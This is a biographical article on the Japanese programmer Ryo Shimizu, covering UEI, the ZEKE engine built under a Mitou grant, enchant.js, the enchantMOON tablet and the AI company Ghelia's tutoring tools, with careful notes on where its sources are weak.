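# Ryo Shimizu (shi3z): programmer, founder of UEI and AI entrepreneur

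## Early programming career, the founding of UEI and the Mitou award

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮, born in 1976) is a Japanese programmer and company founder who goes by shi3z online. He became known in Japan as head of the Tokyo software company UEI (Ubiquitous Entertainment Inc.), which put the enchantMOON handwriting tablet on sale in 2013, and later as co-founder of the AI company Ghelia and a writer of popular books on programming and AI. Most public information about his early career comes from Shimizu himself, through interviews and author profiles. The one large exception is the government's file on a software project he carried out in 2004 and 2005.

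### University, Microsoft and Dwango

Shimizu comes from Nagaoka, in Niigata Prefecture. He attended the University of Electro-Communications, a national technical university in Tokyo, according to *Shimizu Ryō*, a short author profile on the news site nippon.com. He told the journalist Ryotaro Washio that he entered university in 1994, in *あらゆる産業がAI化する時代を、僕らが作る* (roughly, "We Will Build the Age When Every Industry Runs on AI"), an interview from about late 2020 on the website of Globis Capital Partners, an investor in Ghelia. He remembered the mid-1990s as the dawn of the internet, when one company after another announced that it would do business online and many people doubted that anything would come of it.

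According to the same profile, Shimizu was "involved in developing the operating system for Microsoft's next-generation game console" while still a student. The console was probably Sega's Dreamcast, because Microsoft's own Xbox did not go on sale until 2001 and Shimizu had left for his next job in 1998. On May 21, 1998, Microsoft (1998) announced that it would supply an optimized version of Windows CE, its operating system for small devices, for the Dreamcast, which Sega planned to release in Japan that November. The package included DirectX, Microsoft's set of programming interfaces for games. The profile probably confuses Sega's hardware with Microsoft's software. This is an inference from dates, though, and "involved in" could mean anything from writing part of the system to testing it.

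In 1998 he joined Dwango, which dates its founding to August 1997. Most Japanese people now know the company for the video site Niconico, which launched in December 2006, after Shimizu had left.

Shimizu's fullest description of his Dwango years is in podcast notes on the technology site TechWave. The notes are undated, but he talks about an iPhone app and Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, so the conversation took place that summer at the earliest. They are not a transcript and include only remarks that the interviewer found interesting. By Shimizu's account, Dwango told him when he joined that he did not have to do anything, and paid him 300,000 yen anyway. He spent six months making more than 30 prototypes that nobody had ordered, including networked versus games, web-based groupware and what he called the world's fastest HTTP server (the program that sends web pages to browsers).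 He also wrote about one business proposal a month. He said that every proposal succeeded and led to a job worth around 20 million yen, so he thought the company had not lost money on him.

If the 300,000 yen was a monthly salary, six such proposals would have brought in about 120 million yen against 1.8 million in pay. Claims of a 100% success rate tend to get exaggerated as they are retold. The general account of a programmer who was free to work as he liked and also turned out to be good at selling is more believable than the exact numbers, and Shimizu's later career supports it.

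Shimizu's most important introduction in this period came through Dwango, which led him to people at NTT, Japan's former telephone monopoly. He hit it off with a man identified in the interviewer's notes only as "Natsuno". This is almost certainly Takeshi Natsuno, who launched the i-mode mobile internet service at NTT's phone company DoCoMo, as Kadokawa's *Takeshi Natsuno* recounts. Natsuno later joined Dwango, and in 2021 he became chief executive of the publisher Kadokawa, with which Dwango had merged. Shimizu made a hit game for mobile phones, but the notes do not include its name.

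His last post in the group was vice president of Dwango North America, which he held until he founded UEI in 2003. The nippon.com profile doesn't give a start date for the post or describe the work. Other profiles skip these years. The biographical note to the Globis interview, for example, says that Shimizu "wandered the world as a programmer" and then set up Ghelia in 2017. This doesn't contradict the 2003 date, since Shimizu told Washio that he had run UEI for about 14 years when the Ghelia venture came up, which also puts UEI's founding around 2003.

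### What UEI was for, and what it sold

Shimizu told TechWave that he started a company because he wondered whether he could make a period like his first six months at Dwango last forever. UEI would do research and then get the results into people's hands. Its stated purpose was to make humanity happy by building things that make people happy.

The best evidence of who UEI's early customers were is a one-page project summary that the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a Japanese government body, put online. In the summary, *ワークフロー指向の文章アプリケーションプラットフォームの開発* ("Development of a Workflow-Oriented Text Application Platform"), Shimizu reported that six companies, which he did not name, had decided to adopt UEI's ZEKE SQUARE for eight services. ZEKE SQUARE was middleware, or ready-made software, on which customers could build their own community websites. UEI's early customers were therefore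 businesses that wanted an online community but did not want to program one from scratch.

UEI also seems to have relied on contract development, writing software for other firms. Years later Shimizu told Washio that he had hoped the enchantMOON tablet would eventually help win contract work, which suggests that contracts were already the company's main source of income. He said in the same interview that he had never learned management in a large organization and ran the company on instinct. UEI nonetheless grew to about 130 people.

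When its president applied for a government grant in 2004, UEI was still a *yūgen gaisha*, a form of limited company that Japanese law then offered to small businesses.

### The Mitou program

Mitou (未踏, "untrodden") began in 2000 as a public scheme to fund individual software developers. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) explained the reasoning in a 2005 press release, *１３名の天才プログラマー／スーパークリエータを発掘* ("Thirteen Genius Programmers / Super Creators Discovered"). It argued that many of the world's successful programs came from gifted individuals working over a fairly short time, and that Japan had produced few such cases but probably had more people capable of them than anyone had noticed. IPA ran the program, which was meant to find these people.

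Mitou was unusual among government grants because individual project managers, rather than a selection committee, chose the projects using their own judgment. Each manager had a strong record in the field, and also supervised the work and graded the result. A separate administrative organization helped with mentoring and paperwork so that the developers could concentrate on developing. At the end, the manager could name their best developers "genius programmer / Super Creator", usually shortened to Super Creator.

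The advantage of this design is that a single manager can fund an unusual project, whereas a committee tends to fund whatever nobody objects to. The drawback is that the title reflects the opinion of one person, who had also picked the project. The managers didn't share a standard either. Hideyuki Nakashima, a manager in Shimizu's round, wrote in his evaluation of another project that IPA had never clearly defined "genius programmer" and "Super Creator". He made his own distinction, in which a genius programmer builds systems, while a Super Creator designs them and can get other people to build them. He then gave a student the title only in the Super Creator sense, because he hesitated to call anyone on that four-person team a genius.

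Shimizu applied in the second round of 2004, and METI announced the results on October 10, 2005, so either year may appear beside his title. There are two ways of counting the entrants because a developer could submit the same proposal to several managers. The figures for two other rounds come from IPA's lists, *2000年度【未踏】「スーパークリエータ」* for the program's first year and *2004年度上期【未踏本体】「スーパークリエータ」* for the first half of 2004.

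| Round | Applications | Separate proposals | Accepted | Super Creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 306 | 205 | 55 | 12 |
| 2004, first round | 328 | 189 | 40 | 15 |
| 2004, second round (Shimizu's) | 230 | 137 | 46 | 13 |

Shimizu's round was the easiest of these three to get into. Managers accepted about a third of the separate proposals, compared with roughly a fifth in the round before. Of the accepted projects, 28% then earned the Super Creator title, compared with 22% in 2000 and 35% in early 2004. The award was still selective, since fewer than one proposal in ten led to the title, and by METI's count only 75 people had received it since the program began.

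Six of the 13 winners were graduate students, and most of the others worked at universities, research institutes or large corporations. Only Shimizu and Higuchi of Gentype Inc. ran their own businesses.

### ZEKE and Nagao's verdict

Shimizu's project manager was Katashi Nagao, a computer scientist at Nagoya University. Another manager that year was Alan Kay, the American computer scientist who conceived the Dynabook, a portable personal computer that children could program. Kay did not supervise Shimizu. METI lists the project as a "workflow-oriented next-generation text application platform". IPA's summary sheet omits "next-generation" and includes a subtitle about an "article orthogonalization engine" called ZEKE.

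ZEKE began with Shimizu's complaint that Microsoft Office had been the standard for ten years and that text programs had hardly changed in that time, even though information was moving to the web and to formats such as XML, which label each part of a document by what it is. Office programs keep text in files inside folders, so a paragraph that someone needs in an email, a report and a web page ends up as three separate copies. ZEKE instead broke information into its smallest useful units, which Shimizu called articles, and attached descriptive labels, or metadata, to each. Programs then searched for articles by their labels.

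In geometry, "orthogonal" describes directions at right angles, and here it seems to mean that the ways of looking something up are independent of one another. An article with a sender, a date and a project attached can be found by searching for any of these, or a combination, so nobody has to decide beforehand which folder it belongs in. One use that Shimizu demonstrated was putting tasks in a single queue. His example used only email, but the queue could include anything stored in ZEKE, whichever program had created it.

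ZEKE was a code library for the Java programming language, with support for PHP and other languages planned. It had no fixed schema, so developers could add new kinds of data without redesigning the database. It stored everything in MySQL, a conventional database that requires a fixed schema, but Shimizu planned to replace MySQL with a database of his own. ZEKE SQUARE, the community-site product, was officially the sample application, meant to prove that the engine worked. Customers could add community functions to a normal web page by inserting a few special tags.

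METI printed Nagao's assessment in full. He found the system extremely simple but thought it seemed highly useful, because splitting information into small labelled units let people use it much more freely than files and directories did. The same information could take whatever form suited the purpose. He thought the approach had great promise. He credited Shimizu with designing and implementing the whole system and with an original idea, and praised his final presentation as very easy to follow and persuasive. He also noted that Shimizu had quickly put the results to practical use and already had several installations. He concluded that Shimizu "sufficiently" had the abilities of a Super Creator.

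Another manager, Kyoji Umemura, justified the title for Daisuke Okanohara, then a master's student at the University of Tokyo, on the grounds that his text-analysis software used memory more than ten times as efficiently as existing methods of its kind. Nagao gave no such figure for ZEKE, and part of his praise for Shimizu's usefulness, promise and persuasive presentation reappears nearly word for word in his evaluation of Yoshihiko Suko, the other developer he gave the title to in that round. Shimizu's evaluation differs in citing customers. The award is good evidence that Shimizu could design a working system, explain it and sell it within the span of a grant. It is weaker evidence of exceptional programming skill, which is what "genius programmer" suggests to most people who read it in an author's biography.

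### Augmented reality and ZeptoPad

By the time of the TechWave podcast, UEI had become a *kabushiki gaisha* (joint-stock company), and Shimizu's interests had moved on from text. He wanted UEI to act as a "translator" of university research. He thought that cutting-edge research tends to stay within academia, and that researchers are bad judges of what will sell because the public often enjoys things researchers consider trivial. He gave the example of mobile phone wallpaper.

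The research he most wanted to translate was augmented reality (AR), which overlays information on what a person sees. His reference point was *Dennō Coil*, an NHK animated series in which children wear glasses that do this. He contrasted it with Second Life, the online virtual world then in fashion, arguing that a nearly realistic simulation only draws attention to its flaws, so it may be better to use symbols and let the brain supply the rest. He also thought AR could work without images. He imagined a phone that knew its owner's schedule and suggested what to do next, such as eating now or stopping at a bookshop that had a book the owner wanted. He considered car navigation the closest thing to artificial intelligence that existed, and the phone would do the same for daily life. He expected AR to reach the public first as amusement, with directions and advertising among its other uses,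 and he expected keyboards to become unnecessary before long.

The product he had to show, an iPhone notepad called ZeptoPad, was more modest. It bothered Shimizu that he, a programmer, still used paper notebooks, and he had tried repeatedly to move his notes onto a computer. Zooming in and out had always been the hard part, but on the iPhone he could do it with two fingers. This led him to think that it might be better not to use a pen, though he had evidently changed his mind by the time UEI built a tablet for handwriting.

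## enchant.js and the enchantMOON tablet

UEI released enchant.js in April 2011 to get young people programming games. It is a framework for making small games that play in a browser on a phone or computer, and it uses JavaScript, the language that web browsers run. UEI later built its handwriting tablet, the enchantMOON, partly on enchant.js.

### What the framework does

A browser supplies very little of what a game needs, so without a framework the programmer has to write code that loads the pictures, keeps redrawing the screen, detects when the player touches something and works out whether two objects have collided. These jobs are much the same from one game to the next. A framework provides ready-made code for them, so its user writes only the code specific to their game.

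Asiajin's *enchant.js new HTML5/JavaScript game engine for smartphones* (2011) lists the first release's main features, which included handling sprites (the movable pictures in a two-dimensional game), scrolling a background in several layers and detecting collisions. The engine responded to events such as touches in a similar way to ActionScript, the language of Adobe's Flash, which many web games then used. UEI also gave away graphics from its earlier games, which helped beginners who could program a little but couldn't draw.

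The sample program in the introductory file of *enchant.js* is a few lines long. It starts the framework, creates a game screen of 320 by 320 pixels, makes a label with the text "Hello, enchant.js!" and adds the label to the game's main scene. The framework handles the drawing. The tutorial *How to Make A Simple HTML5 Game With Enchant.js* explains that the framework draws each new item on top of the earlier ones, so a beginner who adds the text before the background will not see the text.

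Collision detection is one example of the work that the framework hides. In the early versions, a user could call "intersect" to check whether two objects overlapped, but the result could be wrong if either object had been rotated or enlarged. In *released enchant.js v0.7.0*, a developer writing as sidestepism (2013) announced a stricter test that allowed for both. It took 1.8 to 2 times as long to compute, so the team kept the quick version as well. Users only had to choose between two function names and did not need to know the geometry behind them.

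### Who made it and who used it

Asiajin called enchant.js the "brainchild" of Ryo Tanaka, who was 19. But in a talk later in 2011, Shimizu said he had planned and made the framework with students, just before UEI opened its Akihabara Research Center that May. The journalist Tsuruaki Yukawa (湯川鶴章) summarized the talk for TechWave. The center was a training project in which UEI meant to teach people aged 16 to 22 everything it could.

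The two accounts are compatible if Tanaka had the idea and wrote most of the code while Shimizu set up the project and helped plan it. That is the most likely division of labor, but Yukawa doesn't mention Tanaka in the summary, and it isn't clear from either account how much code Shimizu wrote.

Shimizu traced the project to the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011. He was on his way to the South by Southwest festival in Texas when they struck, and he spent the following days raising money there. Afterwards he visited the Soma area of Fukushima, where his relatives had all survived but some had lost their homes or workplaces. He said he had always believed that making money was useful to society, but that the disaster made his own wealth look powerless. He did know how to teach children to program.

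This was probably not the only reason for making enchant.js. Asiajin reported that UEI also wanted to make it easier to enter 9leap, its game-making contest. The project's GitHub repository, wise9's *enchant.js* (2011), dates from April 18, 38 days after the earthquake. If Shimizu and the students began after his return from Texas, they had a public beta within about a month.

The framework was free from the start, and users could choose between two open-source licenses. The MIT license allows almost any reuse, while the GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. UEI later dropped the GPL option, and *enchant.js v0.8.3* carries only the MIT license. This made little practical difference because users could already choose MIT.

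UEI promoted enchant.js mainly through events. It worked with D2 Communications to run 9leap, a program that included a student contest, a nine-day challenge open to anyone and one-day programming camps around Japan. Shimizu claimed that university students with no programming experience could make a game the day after a one-day lesson. In August 2011, 9leap and the Japanese chapter of the International Game Developers Association held the Fukushima Game Jam in Minamisoma, within 25 kilometers of the damaged nuclear plant. More than 100 people, 40 of them in Minamisoma and the rest at four satellite sites, made games for 30 hours without a break. Some games used pictures by local children that illustrators from Tokyo had redrawn.

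According to Shimizu, about 30% of the games at the jam used enchant.js. That is a high share for a four-month-old framework, although the organizers of 9leap also ran the event. The project's own description, reproduced on Hatena Bookmark, gives a total of more than 1,000 published games and applications. Most were probably small. One magazine-style programming column on the same page shows how to build a block-breaking game and then a *Space Invaders* clone with the framework.

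enchant.js also attracted some interest abroad. O'Reilly's *Beginning enchant.js Development*, a chapter from an English-language book on the framework, describes "considerable popularity in Japan" and a growing following in other countries. In late 2012 UEI set up a California subsidiary, Enchant.js, Inc., to promote the framework. Together this is good evidence that enchant.js had a real following among learners and hobbyists, but it does not show that professional studios used it. Shimizu himself said it was for simple, old-fashioned mini-games.

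Shimizu's broader argument for teaching people to program was that programs would keep getting shorter until both adults and children could write them. He thought the job of programmer might then disappear, as the job of typist had once everyone could type. He said people would still program for pleasure, much as techniques for killing with a sword had become the sport of kendo. enchantMOON applied the same idea to a whole computer, which its owner was meant to program as well as use.

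### The Dynabook and Alan Kay

In the 1970s Alan Kay worked on the Dynabook, his portable computer for children, with a group at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. It was meant to handle text, pictures and sound, and to let its users redefine even the operating system. Sources disagree about its date because Kay developed the idea over several years. The Computer History Museum dates *Children using the proposed Dynabook (based on Alan Kay drawing)* to 1968, Kay published his proposal in 1972, and *Personal Dynamic Media* (Kay and Goldberg, 1977) described the uses his group had worked out.

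Tablets had most of the Dynabook's physical features by 2013. In the museum's view, one part of the plan, a companion that adjusts to each child's way of learning, remains elusive. Also, few tablets let their owners change how the machine itself behaved, and enchantMOON took up this part of Kay's idea.

Shimizu showed the device to Kay, according to Masuda (増田, 2013), a TechWave writer who knew Shimizu and covered the tablet's launch. Masuda did not report what Kay thought of it. An anonymous commenter in a MetaFilter thread, *You seem to have paid a fairly high price for your happiness* (2013), wrote that "it seems like he liked it" and that the company was saving the details for later. The meeting probably happened, since two separate accounts mention it, but this secondhand, anonymous remark is very weak evidence that Kay liked the device.

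Around this time, Kay wrote about the Dynabook for Japanese readers in *What is a Dynabook?*, an afterword to a book that teaches elementary school children to use the programming environment Scratch. Looking back at his proposal after 41 years, he was struck by how much more context people now needed to understand it. In Scratch, children make programs by snapping blocks together on the screen, and UEI chose blocks for enchantMOON too.

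### The designers and the hardware

UEI brought in several people from outside the computer industry. According to Masuda, film director Shinji Higuchi and philosopher Hiroki Azuma took part from the design stage. Illustrator Yoshitoshi Abe, known for the anime series *Serial Experiments Lain*, designed the hardware. Masuda also gave Higuchi's title at UEI as "CVO", without spelling it out.

Higuchi's best-documented contribution is a set of short promotional films, which UEI prepared for the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas in January 2013. Masuda claims some credit for them, saying that he was chatting with Shimizu and Higuchi when he asked whether Higuchi would be making a film for the product. Shimizu had not thought of it, but he asked Higuchi, who agreed. Azuma's contribution is much less clear. The launch coverage lists him among the people involved but does not credit him with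 any particular feature or decision.

The name came from Shimizu's visit to NASA in Houston, where he saw a Saturn rocket, the type that took astronauts to the moon. He told Masuda that it was much smaller than he had imagined, and that he was shocked something that size could go so far. He hoped a compact device could likewise extend what people can do.

UEI announced the Japanese sale on April 19, 2013, at 39,800 yen including tax, with these specifications:

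| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Processor | AllWinner A10, 1.2 GHz |
| Memory and storage | 1 GB and 16 GB |
| Screen | 8 inches, 1024 × 768 pixels, color |
| Input | Touch panel and active digitizer pen |
| Wireless | Wi-Fi (802.11b/g/n) |
| Cameras | Front and rear |
| Battery | 5,000 mAh |

The tablet also had a handle, which doubled as a stand. Buyers in the first batch got a strap with a pen holder.

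### Four names for the software

Launch reports described the tablet's operating system differently. Masuda wrote that UEI had based the tablet on Android 4.0 and enchant.js, but listed its operating system as MOONPhase in the specifications. The Bridge, a startup news site, called the operating system "Enchant OS" and reported that UEI had developed it with enchant.js and microZEKE, the company's own middleware for building Android-based platforms.

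These names most likely describe different layers of one system. The bottom layer was Android, Google's operating system for phones and tablets, which ran on a Linux kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. microZEKE adapted Android to UEI's purposes. enchant.js ran the programs that users wrote and probably parts of the interface. MOONPhase was UEI's name for the whole operating system, and "Enchant OS" appears to be another name for it. The name microZEKE recalls ZEKE, the text engine from Shimizu's Mitou project, but the similarity doesn't prove that the two shared any code.

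### A link that changes the pen

UEI called enchantMOON a "Hypertext Authoring Tablet". Hypertext is text with links in it, as on the web, and the tablet let people make such links between their own handwritten pages. Masuda described one use that shows how handwriting, links and programming fitted together. Suppose that a student wants to keep an essay plan on one page and her corrections on another:

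1. She switches on the tablet, which opens on a blank black canvas, and writes her plan with the pen. One of the words she writes is "corrections".
2. She links that word to a second page. According to Softpedia's *EnchantMoon Handwriting Tablet for Creatives Arrives in the US This Fall*, drawing a circle around part of a note brought up a menu for editing or moving it. She may have made the link in a similar way, but Masuda wrote only that linking was easy.
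3. She attaches a program to the link by putting together blocks on the screen. In words, the program is "when someone follows this link, make the pen red and thick".
4. She follows the link. The tablet opens the second page and runs her program, so the next line she draws is thick and red.

The blocks stood for JavaScript that worked with enchant.js, and more experienced users could write the JavaScript directly. Unlike an ordinary web link, a link on the tablet changed the user's tool as well as the page, so she could set up a page for corrections that always began with a red pen. Masuda wrote that people could program the tablet's basic operations in the same way, which was the closest it came to the Dynabook.

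Users could also open other functions by drawing. A user who drew a circle or polygon and wrote "camera" inside it got a viewfinder in that shape, and could then write on the photo. The tablet recognized handwriting automatically, so users could also search their notes or the web with a handwritten word. Shimizu wanted to eventually let people program home appliances too. He gave the example of an air conditioner owner writing a control program on enchantMOON and sending it to the machine.

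enchantMOON is fairly described as an original attempt by UEI at one part of Kay's plan for the Dynabook. Masuda's conclusion that it had gone beyond the Dynabook was too generous. He wrote before the tablet went on sale, after a briefing from its maker, and nothing he described would have adjusted to how a particular child learned.

### Orders and first reactions

UEI began taking orders for the tablet on its website on April 23, 2013. The Bridge reported that more than 1,000 orders sold out the available stock in an hour, and UEI then paused sales until it could produce another batch. At 39,800 yen each, 1,000 tablets would have brought in about 40 million yen. That was a strong start for a small company's first tablet, although UEI had raised 500 million yen from the venture capital firm Jafco. The order count covers only the first hour, so it doesn't show how many tablets UEI eventually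 sold.

The Bridge's reporter queued for more than an hour at the launch event in Tokyo and gave up without getting in. The company said 250 people were waiting to try the tablet.

Reactions to the hardware were more mixed. In the MetaFilter thread, begun in January 2013, several people were excited simply because Abe had designed it. Another commenter was sorry that UEI "went cheap on the hardware" by choosing the AllWinner A10. One joked that the handle looked like a toilet roll holder, and another thought it limited the tablet to an upright position. In 2014, when UEI was planning a US release for that fall, Softpedia called the device "pretty bulky and thick" and compared it to a rugged tablet.

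The commenters were judging an announcement, Masuda had seen a demonstration, and Softpedia mostly described specifications and appearance, so the early excitement shows only that the idea was attractive. The complaint about the processor was reasonable, because recognizing handwriting while running users' programs takes a fair amount of computing power. But only people who had used the finished tablet for some time could say whether it was slow and how well it recognized their handwriting.

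### Why Shimizu built it, and the code that remains

In 2013 Shimizu talked about human potential, and The Bridge reported that UEI hoped to digitize all the world's paperwork. He was more down-to-earth when he spoke to Washio about seven years later. He said he had expanded UEI as far as he could by himself and decided to do exactly what he wanted for once, and that the contract work he hoped for could come later.

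The two explanations don't conflict, since a person can believe in a product and also build it to please himself, but the later one fits the product better. A company trying mainly to sell as many tablets as possible would hardly have started with a black canvas, a programmable pen and a handle. If Shimizu wanted enchantMOON to show other companies what UEI could do, it had some success. He said several companies approached him because of it, including Sony CSL, his later partner in Ghelia.

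The source code of enchantMOON's Linux kernel, which came from UEI, was publicly available many years after the tablet's launch. Ghelia's company profile on Findy, a recruitment site for engineers, lists the repository. Linux is under the GPL, which requires a company that sells a device with a Linux kernel to make that kernel's source available, and UEI may have published it for this reason. The source would help a programmer run other software on the tablet, but it would not be enough to recreate MOONPhase, because the handwriting and linking functions belonged to the layers above the kernel.

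enchant.js is easier to reuse because the whole framework is public. Ghelia's account also has ready-to-use copies of it. Someone last updated the code in the main repository in July 2022, eleven years after the first release, and by November 2025 it had 1,682 stars, which GitHub users give to projects that they like or want to find again.

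## Deep learning research with Sony and the company Ghelia

Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL) was one of several companies that approached Shimizu after seeing enchantMOON. It began joint research with UEI in 2014, and in 2017 the two set up the AI company Ghelia with the investment firm WiL.

The fullest account of this period is Washio's interview, published by Globis Capital Partners. Globis had invested in Ghelia earlier the same year. Washio spoke to Shimizu, to Ghelia's chief operating officer Saito (齋藤真), who had come from Sony, and to Ryohei Minami of Globis. All three had an interest in making Ghelia look good, so they are most believable when they describe their own difficulties.

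### What deep learning is

Deep learning is a way of getting a computer to learn a task from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. It uses a neural network, a program made up of many layers of simple calculations. To recognize a handwritten character, the first layer takes the brightness of each pixel, multiplies these numbers by adjustable "weights", adds them up, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives a score to each possible character. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. During training, the computer compares each answer with the correct one and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network can usually read handwriting that was not among them.

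### The Delta Project and deel

UEI and Sony CSL called their joint research the Delta Project. According to Sony CSL's short web page *GHELIA*, the project produced AI applications for processing handwriting, recognizing images and searching technical documents. Handwriting was an obvious place to start after enchantMOON. Document search was also close to Shimizu's earlier work, since his Mitou project was about finding pieces of text without knowing where someone had filed them. Sony CSL does not report how accurate any of these tools were.

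When Sony CSL announced Ghelia, it described the research more grandly, as an attempt to extend human thinking by developing hardware, an operating system, applications and a network platform together. The list of tools probably better reflects what the researchers had working.

UEI also released deel, a Python tool for building deep learning programs. It is unclear whether deel came out of the Delta Project. It hid the routine work of building neural networks so that users could write very short programs, much as enchant.js did for games. Deel ran on Chainer, an open-source deep learning framework from Preferred Networks, whose co-founder Daisuke Okanohara had become a Super Creator in the same Mitou round as Shimizu.

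The first example in the introductory file of Ghelia's *Deel* is a five-line program that loads the image-recognition network GoogLeNet, uses it to classify a picture and displays the labels. Another example classifies webcam images continuously and saves a photo whenever the top label is "Band". To train a network, the user supplies lists of training and test images and writes a short function for *Deel* to run on each batch.

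The most ambitious example connects deel to a simulated world made with the game engine Unity. One network extracts the important features from the screen image, and a second uses them to choose an action and learn from the outcome. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

UEI promised that users could create their own neural network application "in a second". That was reasonable for the five-line example, because GoogLeNet was already trained. Training a network on new images still took time, computing power and a good collection of pictures.

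### Why Shimizu wanted a partner

Shimizu told Washio that Sony CSL approached him just as he was realizing he could not make UEI any bigger by himself. After about 14 years, he had concluded that he couldn't manage an organization of more than 20 people. By then, more than 20 people reported directly to him, and the company had about 130.

A company of 130 people can work well if its president deals with a handful of managers who each run part of it. Shimizu had over 20 direct subordinates, so he probably had too few managers between himself and everyone else, or didn't leave enough decisions to the ones he had. He later said that he had made every final decision himself, which fits this explanation.

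Saito had been a director of Sony Global Education, which Sony set up alone in 2015 and staffed mainly with its own people. He found that people with the same training and company culture tended to have similar ideas. Sony CSL therefore started an incubation program to work with outsiders, and its partnership with UEI was part of that program.

Shimizu gave two reasons for choosing Sony over the other interested companies. The first was that he trusted Saito and Hiroaki Kitano, the president of Sony CSL. They had put so little money into the project's first year that he wondered what he was supposed to do with it. He told Saito that the next year's budget had to be at least 100 times as large, and Saito agreed and got it. The story is probably true in outline, since Shimizu told it in a joint interview with Saito, who could have corrected him. But neither man gave the amounts. A hundredfold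 increase would pay for a small team if the first budget was 1 million yen, or a sizable company if it was 10 million. The story is therefore better evidence of why Shimizu trusted Saito than of how much Sony was investing in him.

His other reason was Sony's reputation abroad. He had visited foreign companies bought by Japanese firms and seen key people leave because they did not want to work for a Japanese company they had never heard of. At a San Francisco company that Sony had bought, he found that nobody had left and the staff was growing, because people were proud that Sony had chosen them. One acquisition is weak evidence about Sony in general, but the example shows that Shimizu was thinking about foreign markets. Sony CSL also spoke of worldwide expansion when it announced the joint venture.

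### An AI company for everyone

UEI, Sony CSL and WiL, a California firm headed by Gen Isayama, founded Ghelia in June 2017. Its stated aim was to create a "shared environment for people and AI", meaning a platform, including an operating system and hardware, that would let anyone use deep learning. The founders argued that only wealthy companies were adopting AI and that using it took engineering skill. Ghelia would therefore target the many small users whom other AI companies neglected.

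Ghelia's first product was to be GHELIA Studio. Users would upload whatever data they had, and the software would suggest what kinds of AI they could make from it. Once they chose one, training would start automatically. The company planned a beta version for 2017 and a full release for March 2018.

Removing the need to program was a sensible first step, but it left other obstacles. Running GHELIA Studio locally required an Nvidia graphics processor and at least 32 GB of memory, with 128 GB or more recommended, although Ghelia also planned a cloud version. Beginners would also have had trouble telling whether their data was good enough.

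Shimizu more or less conceded the point three years later. He told Washio that Ghelia had been working for some time on an expensive, specialized product, which he compared to Photoshop, but that people who didn't know about AI could not yet use it easily. He didn't name the product, but the description fits GHELIA Studio or a successor. He was also considering a free service that anyone could use, like Google. Ghelia had meant to launch a consumer product in early 2021, but the pandemic forced it to change its plans.

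By then Ghelia mostly served other companies. Saito defended serving businesses first by pointing out that home camcorders had come from technology for broadcasters, and Shimizu said that profits from business clients would pay for consumer products. This is a reasonable way to fund a young company, but Ghelia had started by promising AI for everyone, and by late 2020 its clearest success was with a large tutoring company.

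In October 2018 Ghelia announced a partnership with Cogitai, an American company whose founders included the reinforcement learning researchers Peter Stone and Satinder Singh. Ghelia planned to use Cogitai's reinforcement learning technology for clients in finance, construction and gaming. The announcement covered only plans, so it gives little evidence of whether the partnership worked.

Shimizu's interest in the method came from the game of Go. He told Washio that AI researchers were more amazed by programs that win at Go than by programs that tell cats from dogs, because winning takes analysis, judgment and strategy. He thought AI could likewise make management decisions from a company's accounts, and with enough data make them more accurately than people. One weakness in the comparison is that a company makes a big decision once and may never learn what would have happened otherwise,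 while a Go program can play millions of games under fixed rules, each with a known result.

### The test for Try

Ghelia's best-documented client is Try Group, a Japanese tutoring company. Ryosuke Takarada, an executive officer at Try, described their joint work in *Try Group's ICT Education Strategy amid Education Reforms* (2022). Pupils joining a tutoring school normally took a paper test of 200 or more questions that lasted at least two hours. Saito added that teachers at each branch then had to work out each pupil's weaknesses from the results, so the diagnosis depended on the teacher.

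Ghelia and Try saw early on that AI might do this faster, but Try did not have enough data. Ghelia advised it on what data to collect and how much. Tens of thousands of pupils then took tests that Try had written, and Ghelia used their answers to build the diagnostic system. Saito generally thought that good algorithms were already public, so a project's success depended on the quality of its data.

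The resulting test takes about ten minutes. It uses a small number of answers to estimate how well the pupil understands each unit of a subject. Neither company has explained the calculation in detail, but it probably relies on relationships between answers. A pupil who cannot add fractions, for example, will usually struggle with equations that contain them, so the test would not need to cover every topic. Try's tablet service then uses the estimates to choose what the pupil does next.

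| Rating | Pupil's understanding of the unit | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| ★ | Lacks the basics | Video lesson |
| ★★ | Knows the basics but has not mastered them | Summary of key points |
| ★★★ | Has mastered the unit | Practice problems |

According to Takarada, the short test takes a tenth of the time and agrees 80 to 90% with the results of answering all the questions. The time saving is plausible, since a tenth of two hours is 12 minutes and Saito independently gave a figure of about ten minutes. The agreement figure is harder to interpret, because if most pupils got two stars in most units, a program that always answered "two stars" would also agree fairly often. Takarada also complained that the old paper tests did not measure understanding accurately. If the full set of questions has the same flaw, high agreement means only that the AI reproduces the results of an imperfect test in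 less time. That would still be useful, because pupils would have more time and patience left for studying.

A second tool, the AI Exam Predictor, is for university applicants. A student enters a target university, department and their current level, and the tool picks 50 practice questions based on past exams and the student's strengths and weaknesses. It draws on more than 60 problem books. The educational publisher Obunsha was also a partner in the project. Try launched the tool in August 2020 for 32 universities and had extended it to 129 by September 2021.

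Takarada reported that questions similar to the predicted ones appeared in the fiscal 2020 exams of all 32 original universities, at least where the universities published them. He did not define "similar" or give the share of the 50 questions that matched. Mathematics exams return to the same topics every year, so 50 questions picked by an experienced tutor would probably include some matches too. He also listed well-known universities that students had entered "against-the-odds" with the tool's help, but did not say how many other users had failed to get in.

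The evidence from outside Ghelia is modest. Takarada worked for a client, Try, and so is a better source than Ghelia alone, but Try had helped develop the tools and was selling them. The diagnostic test won an education AI award at the Nikkei xTECH Expo Awards in 2019. Try also expanded its tablet service nationwide in April 2020 and was still promoting it in 2022, which suggests that the tools were commercially worthwhile. None of this shows that pupils learned more, which would require comparing the grades of pupils who used the tools with those of similar pupils who did not.

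### New investors and a smaller job

Ghelia raised money twice in 2020, both times by issuing new shares to chosen investors. Globis invested in April (GLOBIS Capital Partners, *Invested Ghelia Inc., which develops and provides AI solutions for industries*, 2020). Four more investors joined in October, including Norinchukin Bank, the central bank for Japan's farming, fishing and forestry cooperatives. Washio did not report the amounts. Minami said that Ghelia already had several projects bringing in continuing fees when Globis first talked to it. Continuing fees matter for an AI contractor because many clients pay for a trial and then stop.

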